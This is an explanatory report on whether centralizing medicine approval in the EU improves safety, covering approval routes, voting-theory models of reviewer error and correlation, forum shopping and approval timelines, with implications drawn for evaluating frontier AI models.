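# Does Centralizing Technology Approval Across Jurisdictions Improve Safety? Evidence from European Medicines Regulation and Its Implications for Frontier AI

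## How are medicines approved in Europe, and which parts of the process are centralized?

The European Union (EU) approves medicines by several routes. For some drugs, one scientific assessment and one decision cover every member country. For others, national agencies approve the drug themselves and recognize one another's decisions. Both arrangements have operated since 1995, so comparing them provides evidence on whether centralizing approval makes products safer. Governments now face a similar question about frontier AI models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers and public bodies test these models for dangerous abilities or behavior before release, which is called pre-deployment evaluation. Each country can test and decide alone, or share standards, results or decisions with others.

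### From thalidomide to a single European decision

Before the 1960s, most European governments had little effective control over which medicines companies could sell. The thalidomide disaster exposed this weakness. Companies marketed the sedative around the world as exceptionally safe, but by 1961 it had harmed thousands of children, and it was clear that taking it during pregnancy could deform a fetus. Germany had the most victims, according to Feick (2002) in *Regulatory Europeanization, National Autonomy and Regulatory Effectiveness*, a study of how European drug approval developed. France and the United States, two of the few countries that already had a formal public approval procedure, had not let the drug onto their markets. Feick gives the French system little credit for this, because weak enforcement had left it little more than a way to protect the home market.

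The European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, responded with Directive 65/65/EEC in 1965. According to the European Commission's *Study on the experience acquired as a result of the procedures* (2020), which the consultancy EY carried out, the directive established the principle that every medicine on the European market needs a marketing authorization, the legal permission to sell it. The directive also had a commercial aim. If every country applied the same legal tests, each might come to accept the others' approvals, and a company could sell across the common market without repeating the approval process in each country.

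That did not happen, and the Community spent two decades trying to fix the scheme with modest measures. In 1975 it introduced a multi-state procedure, under which national agencies reviewed the same drug one after another or in parallel and kept each other informed. The Community revised the procedure in 1983, but national decisions still diverged. In 1987 it introduced a "concertation" procedure for biotechnology products and other innovative drugs, which added a European assessment before the national agencies decided, but the assessment was not binding.

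Feick attributes the failure to distrust between agencies and to real differences in how they judged drugs. The Community's founding treaty also let each country block imports on public health grounds, so limited common rules could never compel a country to admit a medicine. Feick finds it somewhat ironic that this protection of national autonomy eventually made strong centralization necessary.

In 1993 the member governments adopted laws creating two new approval routes, which began operating in 1995 along with a new agency, now the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The centralized procedure led to one decision for the whole EU. The mutual recognition procedure required countries to accept an authorization that another country had already granted, unless they had serious health concerns. A 2004 reform added the decentralized procedure, in which several countries consider a drug that none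 has yet approved.

Governments kept the centralized procedure narrow. They feared that too many applications would overwhelm the new agency, and they expected experts to agree more easily on novel technologies, where national medical traditions had had less time to form. Companies with older products for one or two national markets also had reasons to prefer their own regulators. As a result, different kinds of drugs went through different routes from the start, which matters for any later comparison of safety.

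The system is about to change again. According to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from the European pediatric research network EPTRI, the EU published a new regulation and a new directive on 3 December 2026. Both enter into force on 23 December, and most provisions apply from December 2028. Until then, Regulation 726/2004 governs the centralized procedure and Directive 2001/83/EC governs the other routes.

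### Which drugs must use the centralized procedure

Under the current regulation a company has no choice of route if its product falls into one of these groups:

- medicines made by certain biotechnological processes, such as recombinant DNA technology;
- advanced therapies, meaning gene therapies, cell therapies and engineered tissues;
- orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases;
- medicines with a new active substance for cancer, HIV/AIDS, diabetes, neurodegenerative disease, autoimmune and other immune disorders, or viral disease.

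Other drugs may use the centralized route if they contain a new active substance, if they represent a significant innovation, or if EU-wide approval would serve patients' interests. Generic copies of centrally approved drugs may use it too. The compulsory list has grown considerably since 1995, when it covered only the biotechnology group. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), the final compromise text of the new law, will extend the requirement to essentially any new active substance, whatever disease it treats, and to priority antimicrobials and certain medicines for children.

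Not all centrally approved medicines contain new active substances. ESWI's *European Medicines Agency EMA 2025 annual report*, a digest by a European group of influenza scientists, reports that the EMA recommended 104 human medicines in 2025, of which 38 had an active substance new to the EU. A safety comparison that counts all centrally approved products therefore covers a different mix of medicines from one that counts only new substances.

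### A new cancer drug in the centralized procedure

Suppose a company has developed a lung cancer pill containing a new substance. It sends the EMA one application with its laboratory, animal and clinical trial results, and normally one brand name for the whole EU. EMA staff check that the file is complete. The agency's main committee, the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), then makes the scientific judgment. Each member country appoints one member and one alternate to the committee, and Iceland and Norway also have representatives. The committee meets once a month, according to Citeline's trade tracker, *European CHMP Opinions and MAA Updates*. At its September 2026 meeting, it recommended 12 new medicines and new uses for another 11, according to EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP)* (2026).

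The committee appoints one of its members as rapporteur, to lead the assessment, and another as co-rapporteur. Both rely on the staff and structures of their home agencies, according to *From Integration to Exclusion* (2019), a legal analysis of the EU's approval routes. If the rapporteur comes from the Swedish agency and the co-rapporteur from the Spanish one, mostly Swedish and Spanish assessors read the trial data. The co-rapporteur either writes a separate report or critiques the rapporteur's, as the committee prefers. Members from the other countries can also comment.

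Assessors may then want longer follow-up of the trial patients, or an explanation of why so many stopped taking the pill. The committee asks the company for the missing material and pauses the legal time limit until the company supplies it. The committee can also ask an official laboratory to test the product, or require an inspection of the factory. The current regulation gives the committee 210 days for its opinion, excluding these pauses, or 150 if it agrees to an accelerated assessment. The new law reduces the standard limit to 180 days and lets the committee end an assessment early if it finds within 90 days that the data are too poor or immature and the company does not fix them.

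At the end the committee votes on whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. An absolute majority of members is enough, but the committee usually seeks consensus. In the first five years of the procedure, according to figures that Feick cites, it reached 107 of its 123 positive opinions by consensus and issued only seven negative ones. A company that receives a negative opinion can ask for a re-examination. The committee then reviews only the points the company disputes, using only data that existed when it gave the first opinion, so the company cannot support its case with a new trial at this stage.

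The CHMP's opinion is legally only advice, but in practice it settles the matter. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the decision, and a standing committee of government representatives votes on the draft by qualified majority. The Commission rarely departs from the scientific opinion and must explain its reasons in detail if it does. According to Citeline, the usual time limit for the decision is 67 days after the opinion. Feick's interviewees could recall only two cases from the early years in which the standing committee had sent scientific questions back, and both times the scientists kept to their original view.

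Approval lets the company sell the pill in every member country, while refusal bars it from the entire EU, and no national agency can overrule a refusal. Each country still decides the price and whether public health insurance will pay, and patients in some countries wait much longer than others for a drug that is legal everywhere in the EU. The centralized procedure has never covered availability, but the new law is meant to narrow this gap by letting a country request supply from the company.

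### A generic in the decentralized procedure

Generics are copies of drugs whose legal protection has run out. The maker mainly has to show that the copy behaves in the body as the original does, and does not repeat the original clinical trials. Suppose a company wants to sell a generic blood pressure tablet in Austria, Denmark, Poland and Portugal, and no country has approved it yet. The company files the same application in all four and chooses one, perhaps Denmark, as the reference member state, which leads the assessment.

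The Danish agency has 120 days to draft its report, during which the other three agencies can raise doubts and suggest changes. If the agencies agree, the procedure closes; otherwise they have up to 90 more days to reach agreement. Each of the four countries then has 30 days to issue its own authorization, so the company ends up with four national authorizations based on one Danish assessment. A country may refuse only if it sees a potential serious risk to public health, and its refusal starts a dispute procedure that can end in a binding EU decision.

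Mutual recognition differs mainly in that Denmark has already approved the tablet, perhaps years ago, and the company now wants to add the other three countries. The Danish agency has 90 days to update its old report, the other agencies have 90 days to approve it, and 30 days remain for the formal national decisions. The time limits look similar to those of the decentralized procedure, but the other three agencies have much less influence, because Danish patients may already be taking the drug and the agencies must ask Denmark to reopen its own decision to get any change.

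The purely national route is the simplest and the least used for drugs of wider interest. One agency assesses the drug for its own territory, with no input from abroad. A company that wants approval in a second country must use mutual recognition if one country has already approved the drug, or the decentralized procedure if it is applying to several countries at once.

Generic makers can therefore choose between procedures, and the Commission's 2020 study describes how companies choose. Research-based companies tend to prefer the centralized procedure, which they consider robust. The decentralized and mutual recognition procedures let a company pick its countries, usually based on prices and reimbursement. The study also found these two procedures less burdensome for regulators but less predictable for applicants, because national agencies apply the rules differently.

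### Four functions that a system can centralize

An approval system does at least four jobs, and each can be done at a different level of government. It (1) sets standards for the evidence a company must submit and the test a product must pass, (2) assesses the evidence, (3) makes a legally binding decision on whether the product may be sold, and (4) monitors the product in use and removes it if it proves harmful.

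| Route | Setting standards | Assessing evidence | Deciding | Monitoring and removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | EU law | Two national agencies lead; a committee of experts from all member countries reviews | European Commission, for the whole EU | EU committees review concerns; the Commission decides |
| Decentralized | EU law | One national agency leads; the other chosen countries comment on its work | Each chosen country | National agencies supervise; joint EU review of serious concerns |
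| Mutual recognition | EU law | One national agency, which has already approved the drug; the others check its report | Each country asked | National agencies supervise; joint EU review of serious concerns |
| Purely national | EU law | One national agency alone | That country | That agency; joint EU review if a concern reaches the EU level |

The standards are the same for every approval route. A drug sold only in Portugal must still meet EU rules on quality, safety and efficacy, and a centralized application must include the information that the directive on national approvals requires.

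Safety monitoring is fairly uniform across approval routes. According to the Dutch regulator, the MEB, a single EU safety committee created in 2012 reviews serious concerns about all drugs. Its recommendation on a centrally approved drug goes to the CHMP and then to the Commission, whose ruling is binding. For other drugs, the recommendation goes to a coordination group of the national agencies, which can act at once if its members are unanimous and otherwise must leave the decision to the Commission. If one country suspends a nationally approved drug on safety grounds, this automatically triggers a joint review. A country can also pull a centrally approved drug from its own market in an emergency, but only until the EU institutions have ruled.

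The routes therefore differ mainly in the assessment and decision columns, and even there they differ less than their names suggest. The EMA, which had about 800 employees and a budget of €331 million in 2017, mainly coordinates. The assessors come from the same national agencies that handle generics in the decentralized procedure, and in principle one person could work on both. The Commission's study found that a few prominent countries supplied a large share of the lead assessors, though the share was slightly smaller in 2017 than in 2010, and that smaller countries had begun to take part through multinational teams.

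The centralized procedure adds a second lead assessment, scrutiny by experts from every country, and a single decision. The study describes the first two as both a strength and a drawback, because duplicate work and the formal involvement of every national agency take a great deal of expert time. If centrally approved drugs prove safer or less safe, the cause is unlikely to be a separate corps of European scientists, since the procedure has no such corps.

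### Harmonizing standards and centralizing decisions

In a fragmented regime, each jurisdiction writes its own tests and makes its own decisions. In a harmonized regime, jurisdictions share standards or accept common test results, but each may still decide for itself. In a centralized regime, one decision binds all jurisdictions. European medicines regulation was close to fragmented before 1965. It was harmonized from then until 1995, and its formal rules became more uniform over time. Since 1995 the EU has had a mixed system, in which some drugs get a single EU-wide decision and countries have a qualified duty to accept each other's decisions on the rest.

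The thirty years in the middle are the best evidence that harmonizing differs in kind from centralizing. Countries had the same legal tests but still reached different results, which could happen without anyone breaking the rules. For example, two agencies might read the same file on a painkiller that works well but very occasionally damages the liver, and both must ask whether its benefits outweigh its risks. One might approve it because its patients have no good alternative, while the other might reject it because three older painkillers are already on its market. A more detailed directive would not remove this disagreement, because the agencies have the same facts and weigh them differently. Similarly, two governments could accept the same test results on a frontier AI model and still disagree about whether its developer may release it.

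Sharing an assessment while keeping the decisions separate also creates a legal problem. *From Integration to Exclusion* examines what happens when a company or consumer group wants to challenge an approval in court. National courts review national decisions and EU courts review EU decisions, but in most European routes several authorities have shaped the result. If the Polish authorization for the blood pressure tablet rests on a Danish report, a Polish court may be able to review the decision but have no clear power to review the reasoning behind it. The same problem exists in the centralized procedure, where national agencies do the assessing and the Commission issues the decision, but it is less visible because there is only one decision to challenge.

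The political scientist Giandomenico Majone, whom Feick quotes, argued that regulators should centralize first rather than harmonize and see whether trust develops. Until regulators can rely on each other not to act selfishly, he argued, central authority is the only practical way to stop local rules from becoming trade barriers. The European record supports him insofar as three decades of common law and consultation did not produce common decisions. Feick accepts much of this but adds, rightly, it seems, that the failed procedures of 1975 and 1987 taught national regulators to argue with each other in a shared professional language, and that a committee that has to find agreement among experts from every member country could hardly have worked without it.

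## Why might the number of approving authorities affect safety?

A drug agency can err by approving an unsafe product or by refusing one whose benefits exceed its risks. Wrongful approvals are easier to notice because victims and their doctors can eventually identify the cause, as they did with thalidomide. Patients who go without a good drug rarely learn what they missed. Becoming stricter or more lenient reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, an agency needs better evidence, better judgment or a second opinion. The value of a second opinion depends on what happens when the two opinions differ.

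### Reviewers in series and in parallel

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied this problem for organizations in general. In their model, reviewers judge projects that are either good or bad, and each reviewer sometimes makes mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two reviewers approve it in turn. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can launch a project alone, so one can still approve a project that the other rejected.

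Suppose two drug agencies review products independently, and each approves 10% of unsafe products and 90% of safe ones. A hierarchy, in which both must approve, lets through 1% of unsafe products and 81% of safe ones. A polyarchy, in which either can approve, lets through 19% and 99%. The results differ only when the agencies disagree, which happens with 18% of unsafe products and 18% of safe ones. The better system therefore depends on whether these disputed products, which only a polyarchy approves, are worth having on the market.

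The model assumes that there is a correct approval decision for every product and that all reviewers want the same thing, so it covers disagreements in which someone has misread the evidence but not those in which agencies weigh the same facts differently.

### Five authorities and five voting rules

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added the committee, in which n members all review a project and it passes if at least k of them approve. If each member independently approves with probability p, the chance that the project passes is

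P(at least k of n approve) = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. With k = n the formula describes a hierarchy, and with k = 1 a polyarchy.

Suppose five authorities each independently approve 10% of unsafe products and refuse 10% of safe ones, and a product needs at least three approvals to pass. An unsafe product can get exactly three approvals in ten ways, with a total probability of 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%. Four approvals add 0.045% and five add 0.001%, so about 0.9% of unsafe products pass. By the same arithmetic, about 0.9% of safe products are refused.

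| Approvals needed | Unsafe products approved | Safe products refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

If approval by any one of five authorities opens the whole market, an unsafe product has five chances of being wrongly approved. If all five must agree, almost no unsafe products are approved, but a safe product has five chances of being wrongly refused. Requiring a majority reduces both error rates to less than a tenth of a single authority's.

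Sah and Stiglitz show that majority rule is best when the two individual error rates are equal and the pool of projects is neutral, meaning that a project picked at random would on average bring neither gain nor loss. A worse pool calls for a larger consensus. In the five-authority example, a three-of-five rule remains best until the expected harm from the unsafe products in the pool is nine times the expected benefit from the safe ones. Unanimity becomes best only when harm exceeds 729 times benefit. A regulator who wants every authority to agree must therefore believe either that wrongful approvals are catastrophic or that most applications are bad.

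Committees also require more reviews. Every member reviews every product, while a hierarchy stops at the first refusal and a polyarchy at the first approval. In the example, a five-level hierarchy needs on average about 1.1 reviews for an unsafe product and 4.1 for a safe one, while the committee always needs five. But committee members can work at the same time, so they may finish sooner than reviewers who work in sequence.

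None of the European routes matches one of these rules exactly. The centralized procedure is closest to the majority committee. Mutual recognition starts as a polyarchy, since the other countries are supposed to accept the first country's approval. But they may object, and the more seriously they check, the more the route works like a hierarchy, so the same legal text could produce either pattern.

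### One decision for everyone or one for each market

If each authority controls only its own market and the five markets are equal in size, an unsafe product with a 10% chance of approval in each market reaches 10% of the population on average. A single authority with the same error rate, deciding for all five markets, also exposes 10% on average.

The difference is in how exposure is distributed. With a single authority, 90% of unsafe products reach no markets and 10% reach all of them. With five separate authorities, 59% reach no markets, 33% reach one, 7% reach two, and fewer than 1% reach three or more. Under separate authorities, more unsafe products therefore reach at least one market (41% against 10%), but almost none reach all five. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, a related study of how organizations appoint managers, Sah and Stiglitz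 (1986) found that managerial quality varies more over time in a more centralized system.

There are reasons to think that harm is not proportional to the number of people exposed. If it were, only the average would matter, and the two systems would be equally safe. When one of several authorities makes a mistake, the others can learn from it before they approve the product or while few of their patients are taking it. But a single authority that discovers its error can remove the product everywhere at once, while five separate authorities may take years to reach the same conclusion.

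### When authorities make the same mistakes

The 0.9% figure depends on the five authorities erring independently. The original Condorcet jury theorem, as described in *Bridging Dependence* (2026), also assumes independence. If voters are independent, equally competent and more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that a majority vote is correct rises toward certainty as the group grows.

Drug agencies are not independent in this sense. They read the same company's file, so if a trial was too short to reveal liver damage, all five agencies will miss it. Their assessors also learn from the same textbooks, and the agencies talk to each other. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) lists deliberation, common sources of information and strategic voting as reasons why votes are correlated.

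In a simple model, all five authorities reach the same verdict on some fraction of products, as if only one had reviewed them, and judge the rest independently. That fraction is also the correlation between any two authorities' votes. The share of unsafe products approved then changes as follows.

| Correlation | One approval suffices | Majority of five | All five must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
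| 0.2 | 35% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

As authorities' judgments become more correlated, every approval rule performs more like a single authority. Unanimity, which looked almost perfect without correlation, loses most of its protection at a correlation of only 0.2. Correlation makes the one-approval rule safer, because an unsafe product has fewer independent chances of approval when authorities think alike.

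*Odds Law* (2026) expresses the loss as an effective number of reviewers, n / (1 + (n − 1)γ), where γ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand reviewers are worth about ten independent ones. At 0.5, a committee with one member from each of the EU's 27 countries is worth slightly less than two. The formula is only a rough guide, because different patterns of dependence can have the same average correlation and still give majorities of very different accuracy, according to the review of the theory in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026). The review also describes a 1992 result that when groups of voters tend to make opposite mistakes, a majority can do better than it would with independent voters. The divergent medical traditions that frustrated harmonization in the 1970s might therefore be useful inside a committee.

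Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured these correlations for 28 language models that checked facts, mathematical solutions and computer code. Openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6 in their underlying judgments. The paper's formula for majority voting implies that if each reviewer is right 90% of the time and the correlation is 0.5, even an infinitely large committee errs in about 3.5% of cases.

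*Considering Global Development?* offers a partial comparison of drug agencies. It examined 176 products for which companies had asked both the EMA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for special support for promising drugs. The agencies agreed on 63.6% of them. If each had decided by coin toss, they would have agreed on about half. In a narrower set of 58 disagreements, the companies had submitted different data in only seven. These decisions concerned faster development rather than approval, and some disagreements came from differences in program rules, but the two agencies evidently do not always judge the same drug alike.

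### What pooling adds and what it removes

The examples so far give every authority the same fixed error rate, but centralizing may lower it. One agency in a small country may have nobody who understands gene therapy, while a joint system can find the few people in Europe who do. An early commentary from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, noted that the EMA could call on more than 2,100 European experts. If pooling expertise cut the error rate from 10% to 5%, a single joint decision would halve the average exposure to unsafe products compared with five separate decisions.

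Countries can get some of this benefit without centralizing the decision. The National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020) describes regulators using each other's inspection reports, batch certificates and assessments of clinical data. Discussion can help or hurt in a similar way. A member who has spotted a flaw in the trial can alert the others, but a confident lead assessor can also talk them out of justified doubts. Pooling corrects individual errors but makes the remaining ones more likely to be shared.

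Reviewers may also be less strict when they know someone will check their work. In the 1985 discussion-paper version of their first article, Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose how strict to be. Reviewers in the polyarchy chose a higher standard than those in the hierarchy, since nobody would recheck what they approved. Adding a layer of review can therefore make the other reviewers less strict, which offsets part of the protection it provides.

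A separate authority outside the system provides a check that an internal committee cannot. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021 based on its effect on amyloid plaques in the brain. According to *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, the EMA reviewed two trials that had both stopped early for futility and concluded that the benefits did not outweigh the risks. If one body had decided for both continents, the drug would have been approved in both or in neither.

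Separate decisions also let doctors compare patients in a country that has approved a drug with patients in a neighboring country that has not. If every country approves the drug on the same day, there is no untreated population to compare with, and a modest rise in a common disease such as heart attacks is harder to notice. Researchers can also study the disagreements themselves. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) could examine a widening gap between American and European decisions on rare-disease drugs only because the two authorities decide separately.

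### Choosing the most lenient authority

Authorities also differ in strictness. Suppose that four of the five wrongly approve 5% of unsafe products and the fifth wrongly approves 30%. The average is still 10%, so if each authority controlled only its own market, an unsafe product would still reach 10% of the population on average. But if one approval opens all five markets and the company may choose where to apply, it can choose the fifth authority, and 30% of unsafe products would then reach all five markets even if everyone acts honestly.

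*Market approval and strategic interactions between neighboring countries* (2012) models how countries adjust their own standards in response. Two countries choose how carefully to review, and a company then chooses where to submit its product. Under mutual recognition, each country is tempted to avoid the cost of its own review by relying on the other's. When countries can vary the quality of their reviews, this temptation makes reviews in the model no better than guesswork. When quality is fixed, mutual recognition is better than separate review because it avoids duplicating work. Agencies that compete for fees become laxer in some conditions, but stricter when the company's product is very likely to be good, since a company with a good product gains from an accurate review.

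Companies want credible approval as well as lenient review. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, analyze applicants who choose among certifiers. A tougher certifier is more likely to reject a product, but its approval persuades more users. In their model, applicants with attractive products choose more lenient certifiers, because users need less persuading. So if companies flock to a lenient drug agency, that alone does not show that their drugs are bad.

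European law weakens companies' incentive to choose a strict agency, because an authorization permits sale whatever the agency's reputation. A strict agency's report may still meet fewer objections abroad. Prices and reimbursement may also matter more to companies than an agency's strictness.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every authority were equally strict and no company could choose among them, a system in which one approval suffices would lean toward approving too much. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this tendency the unilateralist's curse. It considers several agents who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take an action that affects everyone, and does so if it estimates that the action's value is positive. Because these estimates contain random errors, the most optimistic one determines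 whether anyone acts.

Suppose the true value of an action is −1, and each agent estimates it with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that acts whenever its estimate is positive will act wrongly 16% of the time. With four such agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%, and with 27 it is 99%. The average of the 27 estimates would be close to the truth, but the action happens if even one agent's estimate is positive.

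The curse also works in reverse. If every agent holds a veto, the most pessimistic agent decides and too few actions are taken. The unanimity rule, for example, refuses 41% of safe products. Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents share their information, require a higher estimated value before acting alone, or hold a majority vote, which comes close to the best possible result in their simulations. Deferring to the law helps only if the law covers everyone affected. If each nation follows its own law, the nation with the most favorable view of the action is the most likely to allow it, and the curse reappears among nations.

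The unilateralist's curse applies only to the extent that one country's approval affects others. A purely national approval of a medicine mostly affects that country's patients. Mutual recognition legally extends the approval's effects to other countries. Even without mutual recognition, an approval affects other countries when the product crosses borders without permission, as with an AI model that anyone can download.

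History gives some reason to put less weight on this argument. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from people who ignored the majority view, and they are unsure that their principle would have done more good than harm in the past. They suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was a useful correction. Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes with much evidence. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to them, makes their concession its main point. The same dispute applies to drug regulation, because an agency that approves a valuable drug while its neighbors hesitate is also acting alone.

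### Predictions that the evidence can test

Whether one authority or several is safer depends on error rates and correlations that differ from place to place, so the theory alone does not show which is safer. It does predict which patterns should appear in the European record if a particular mechanism is strong.

- If the EMA's committee members review drugs with real independence, centrally approved drugs should have fewer safety withdrawals and serious new warnings than similar drugs that one country assessed. If the members mostly follow the two lead agencies, the gap should be small.
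- If other countries check a reference member state's work carefully, they should object fairly often and some applications should fail. If they almost never object, one approval in effect opens the market.
- If companies seek out lenient agencies and this harms patients, drugs assessed by the most popular reference member states should do worse after approval than comparable drugs assessed elsewhere.
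- If comparison between countries matters, early warnings about a dangerous drug should often come from countries whose approvals or prescribing differ. If central authority matters more, removal should be faster and more uniform for centrally approved drugs.
- If separate authorities catch different errors, drugs that only one of them approved should fail more often than drugs that both approved. With the 10% error rates above and a pool in which half the applications are unsafe, a product with two independent approvals would be unsafe 1.2% of the time, and a product with a split verdict 50% of the time.

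Wrongful refusals are harder to detect, since a drug that no authority approves leaves no record of the patients it would have helped. Researchers can identify them only when another authority approved the drug and it then proved beneficial.

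## Which route approves drugs faster, and does speed cost safety?

If an agency takes an extra year to approve a good drug, patients who needed it during that year are no better off than if the agency had refused it. An approval route with fewer mistakes may therefore still serve patients worse if it takes much longer.

### Where the time goes in the centralized procedure

By law, the committee has 210 days to give its opinion and the Commission has 67 days to make its decision, a total of 277. In practice the procedure takes much longer, averaging 421 days from the start of the evaluation to the Commission's decision in 2025, according to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*. EMA's *Key figures in 2024* reports averages of 434 days for 2024 and 465 for 2023. Older averages of 346 days for 2009 and 455 for 2013 suggest that the procedure slowed sharply between those years, although the method of counting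 may have changed since.

The legal limits exclude clock stops, the pauses while a company answers questions. These averaged 159 days in 2025, according to EMA's *Key achievements in 2025*. Subtracting them from the total leaves 262 days for the committee and the Commission together, 15 fewer than the law allows. If both kept to their limits, the committee took between 195 and 210 days and the Commission between 52 and 67. The split is approximate because the two averages may cover slightly different sets of applications.

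Companies therefore account for more than a third of the total. Their share was larger in 2022, when clock stops peaked at an average of about 205 days and took longer than the assessment itself, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA Tightens Clock-Stop Rules To Address Impact On Drug Approval Timelines*. The EMA has since made it harder for companies to extend these pauses. Clock stops fell by 46 days between 2022 and 2025, and the total fell by 44 days between 2023 and 2025, so most of the recent improvement probably came from companies answering sooner. Long pauses are not always the company's fault, though, because demanding or unclear questions take longer to answer.

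The accelerated version of the procedure took 209 days in 2025, half the overall average. This somewhat overstates how much faster it is, because the committee can move an application back to the standard timetable if problems emerge, so the drugs that stay on the accelerated timetable are the ones whose reviews went smoothly.

### What the 180-day limit will change

EU governments adopted the reform that introduces the 180-day limit in September 2026 (The Brussels Times, *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions*, 2026), and the European Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November (EPTRI). The committee will keep its 210-day limit until December 2028, when most of the new rules start to apply.

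The EMA expects a simpler committee structure to make the shorter limit possible. The agency will cut its scientific committees for human medicines from five to two, the CHMP and the safety committee, with other experts supporting both. A gene therapy or a children's medicine may now need work from several committees.

Even if the committee saves the full 30 days, the average procedure would be only about 7% shorter, falling from 421 days to 391. Clock stops would still add about five months. The European Commission's 2020 study concluded that the timeframe would be difficult to reduce. Assessors with less time might also send companies more questions and stop the clock more often, in which case the official assessment time would fall but patients would wait just as long.

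### National routes are shorter on paper

The time limits of the decentralized procedure total 240 days, 37 fewer than those of the centralized procedure. The limits for mutual recognition total 210 days, but it starts only after the first country's own review, which can also take up to 210 days. A drug that goes through both steps can therefore take 420 days even if every deadline is met.

Both routes also pause while the company answers questions. In the last step, each agency has to settle a translated label and leaflet and issue its own authorization, which takes some agencies far longer than 30 days. In the earlier example of the blood pressure tablet, the company might start selling in Denmark months before the Portuguese agency finishes its paperwork, although both countries accepted the same Danish assessment.

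It is hard to say how common this is. The Commission's study found that approval procedures generally stay within their legal time limits, but that timeframes in the two national-agency routes vary greatly between countries and need to be more transparent. No one regularly publishes an EU-wide average for these routes that could be compared with the EMA's 421 days.

Such a figure would not settle the matter anyway, because most products in these routes are generics and other drugs with known active substances. Swiss data suggest that reviews of such drugs are not quick. In 2025 Switzerland's national agency took a median of 523 days to approve a generic under its standard procedure and 480 days to approve a new active substance, according to Swissmedic's *Benchmarking 2025* (2026). Swiss generic makers can apply two years before the original drug's data protection expires, so neither they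 nor the agency has much reason to hurry.

For a company that wants to sell a generic in four countries, the decentralized procedure is probably at least as fast as the centralized one, which puts generics on the same timetable as innovative drugs. For a new drug meant for the whole EU, the centralized route has the advantage of finishing on the same date for every country.

### Europe compared with other agencies

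The Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS), a research organization in London, compares each year how long six agencies take to approve new active substances. Al-Faruque (2025) reported the 2024 results in *Japan’s PMDA had shortest review times for new drugs*. The table adds the share of approvals that used a facilitated route, from Swissmedic's *CIRS study on authorisation times for human medicinal products* (2026). Facilitated routes include fast-track review, reliance on another agency's decision and joint reviews by several agencies.

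| Agency | Median time to approval, 2024 | Median filing delay after the first agency, 2024 | Share using a facilitated route, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 290 days | 727 days | 24% |
| United States (FDA) | 356 days | 0 days | 75% |
| Canada | 363 days | 262 days | 55% |
| Australia | 369 days | 219 days | 62% |
| EU (EMA) | 430 days | 49 days | 36% |
| Switzerland | 444 days | 417 days | 68% |

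The EMA was 74 days slower than the FDA in 2024. The Commission's decision could account for most of that gap, since it can take up to 67 days and the FDA, which both assesses drugs and decides on them, has no equivalent step. Switzerland also loses time after the scientific assessment. In 2025 that assessment took 303 days, the shortest after Japan's, but agreeing on the label text took another 119 days.

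Expedited review also explains part of the gap. Median times for expedited reviews differed little in 2024, from 223 days in Canada to 251 in Australia. The EMA's own average for accelerated assessments, 209 days in 2025, is slightly shorter than any of these. The EU can evidently review a drug as fast as other authorities, but it does so less often. CIRS counted no new active substances approved by the EMA under accelerated assessment in 2024, because companies had withdrawn the applications or the EMA had moved them to the standard timetable. The EMA does report an accelerated average for that year, presumably because it counts a wider set of products. However, agencies that use special routes more often are not always faster. Switzerland used them for 68% of its approvals and was the slowest of the six agencies in 2024, while Japan used them least and was the fastest.

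The size of the gap also depends on which drugs are in the sample. For drugs that Switzerland approved in 2025, Swissmedic's benchmarking study found median approval times of 420 days at the EMA and 266 days at the FDA. This 154-day gap is twice the one CIRS found for 2024, and the Commission's step could explain less than half of it. In the previous year's Swissmedic study, the FDA median was about 245 days for only 16 drugs, against 356 days for the 56 drugs that CIRS counted. The claim that Europe is five months slower than America may therefore be true for some drugs but misleading for the rest.

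Patients also wait for companies to apply. Companies usually file with the FDA first and with the EMA soon afterwards. Adding the median filing delay to the median review time roughly estimates how long a drug takes to become legal in each place after its first application anywhere. By that measure, the United States took about 356 days in 2024, the EU 479, Australia 588, Canada 625, Switzerland 861 and Japan 1,017. The EU looks slow among the six agencies only if the count starts when the company applies to each agency.

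Companies have good reason to apply early to the EMA, because one application opens a market of 27 countries. Switzerland, which has a wealthy but small market and its own regulator, shows how a separate system can delay approval. Its agency took 392 days to process applications for new active substances in 2025, 28 fewer than the EMA had taken for the same drugs. But companies had applied to Switzerland a median of 362 days later than to the EMA, and Swiss approval came 212 days after the EU's.

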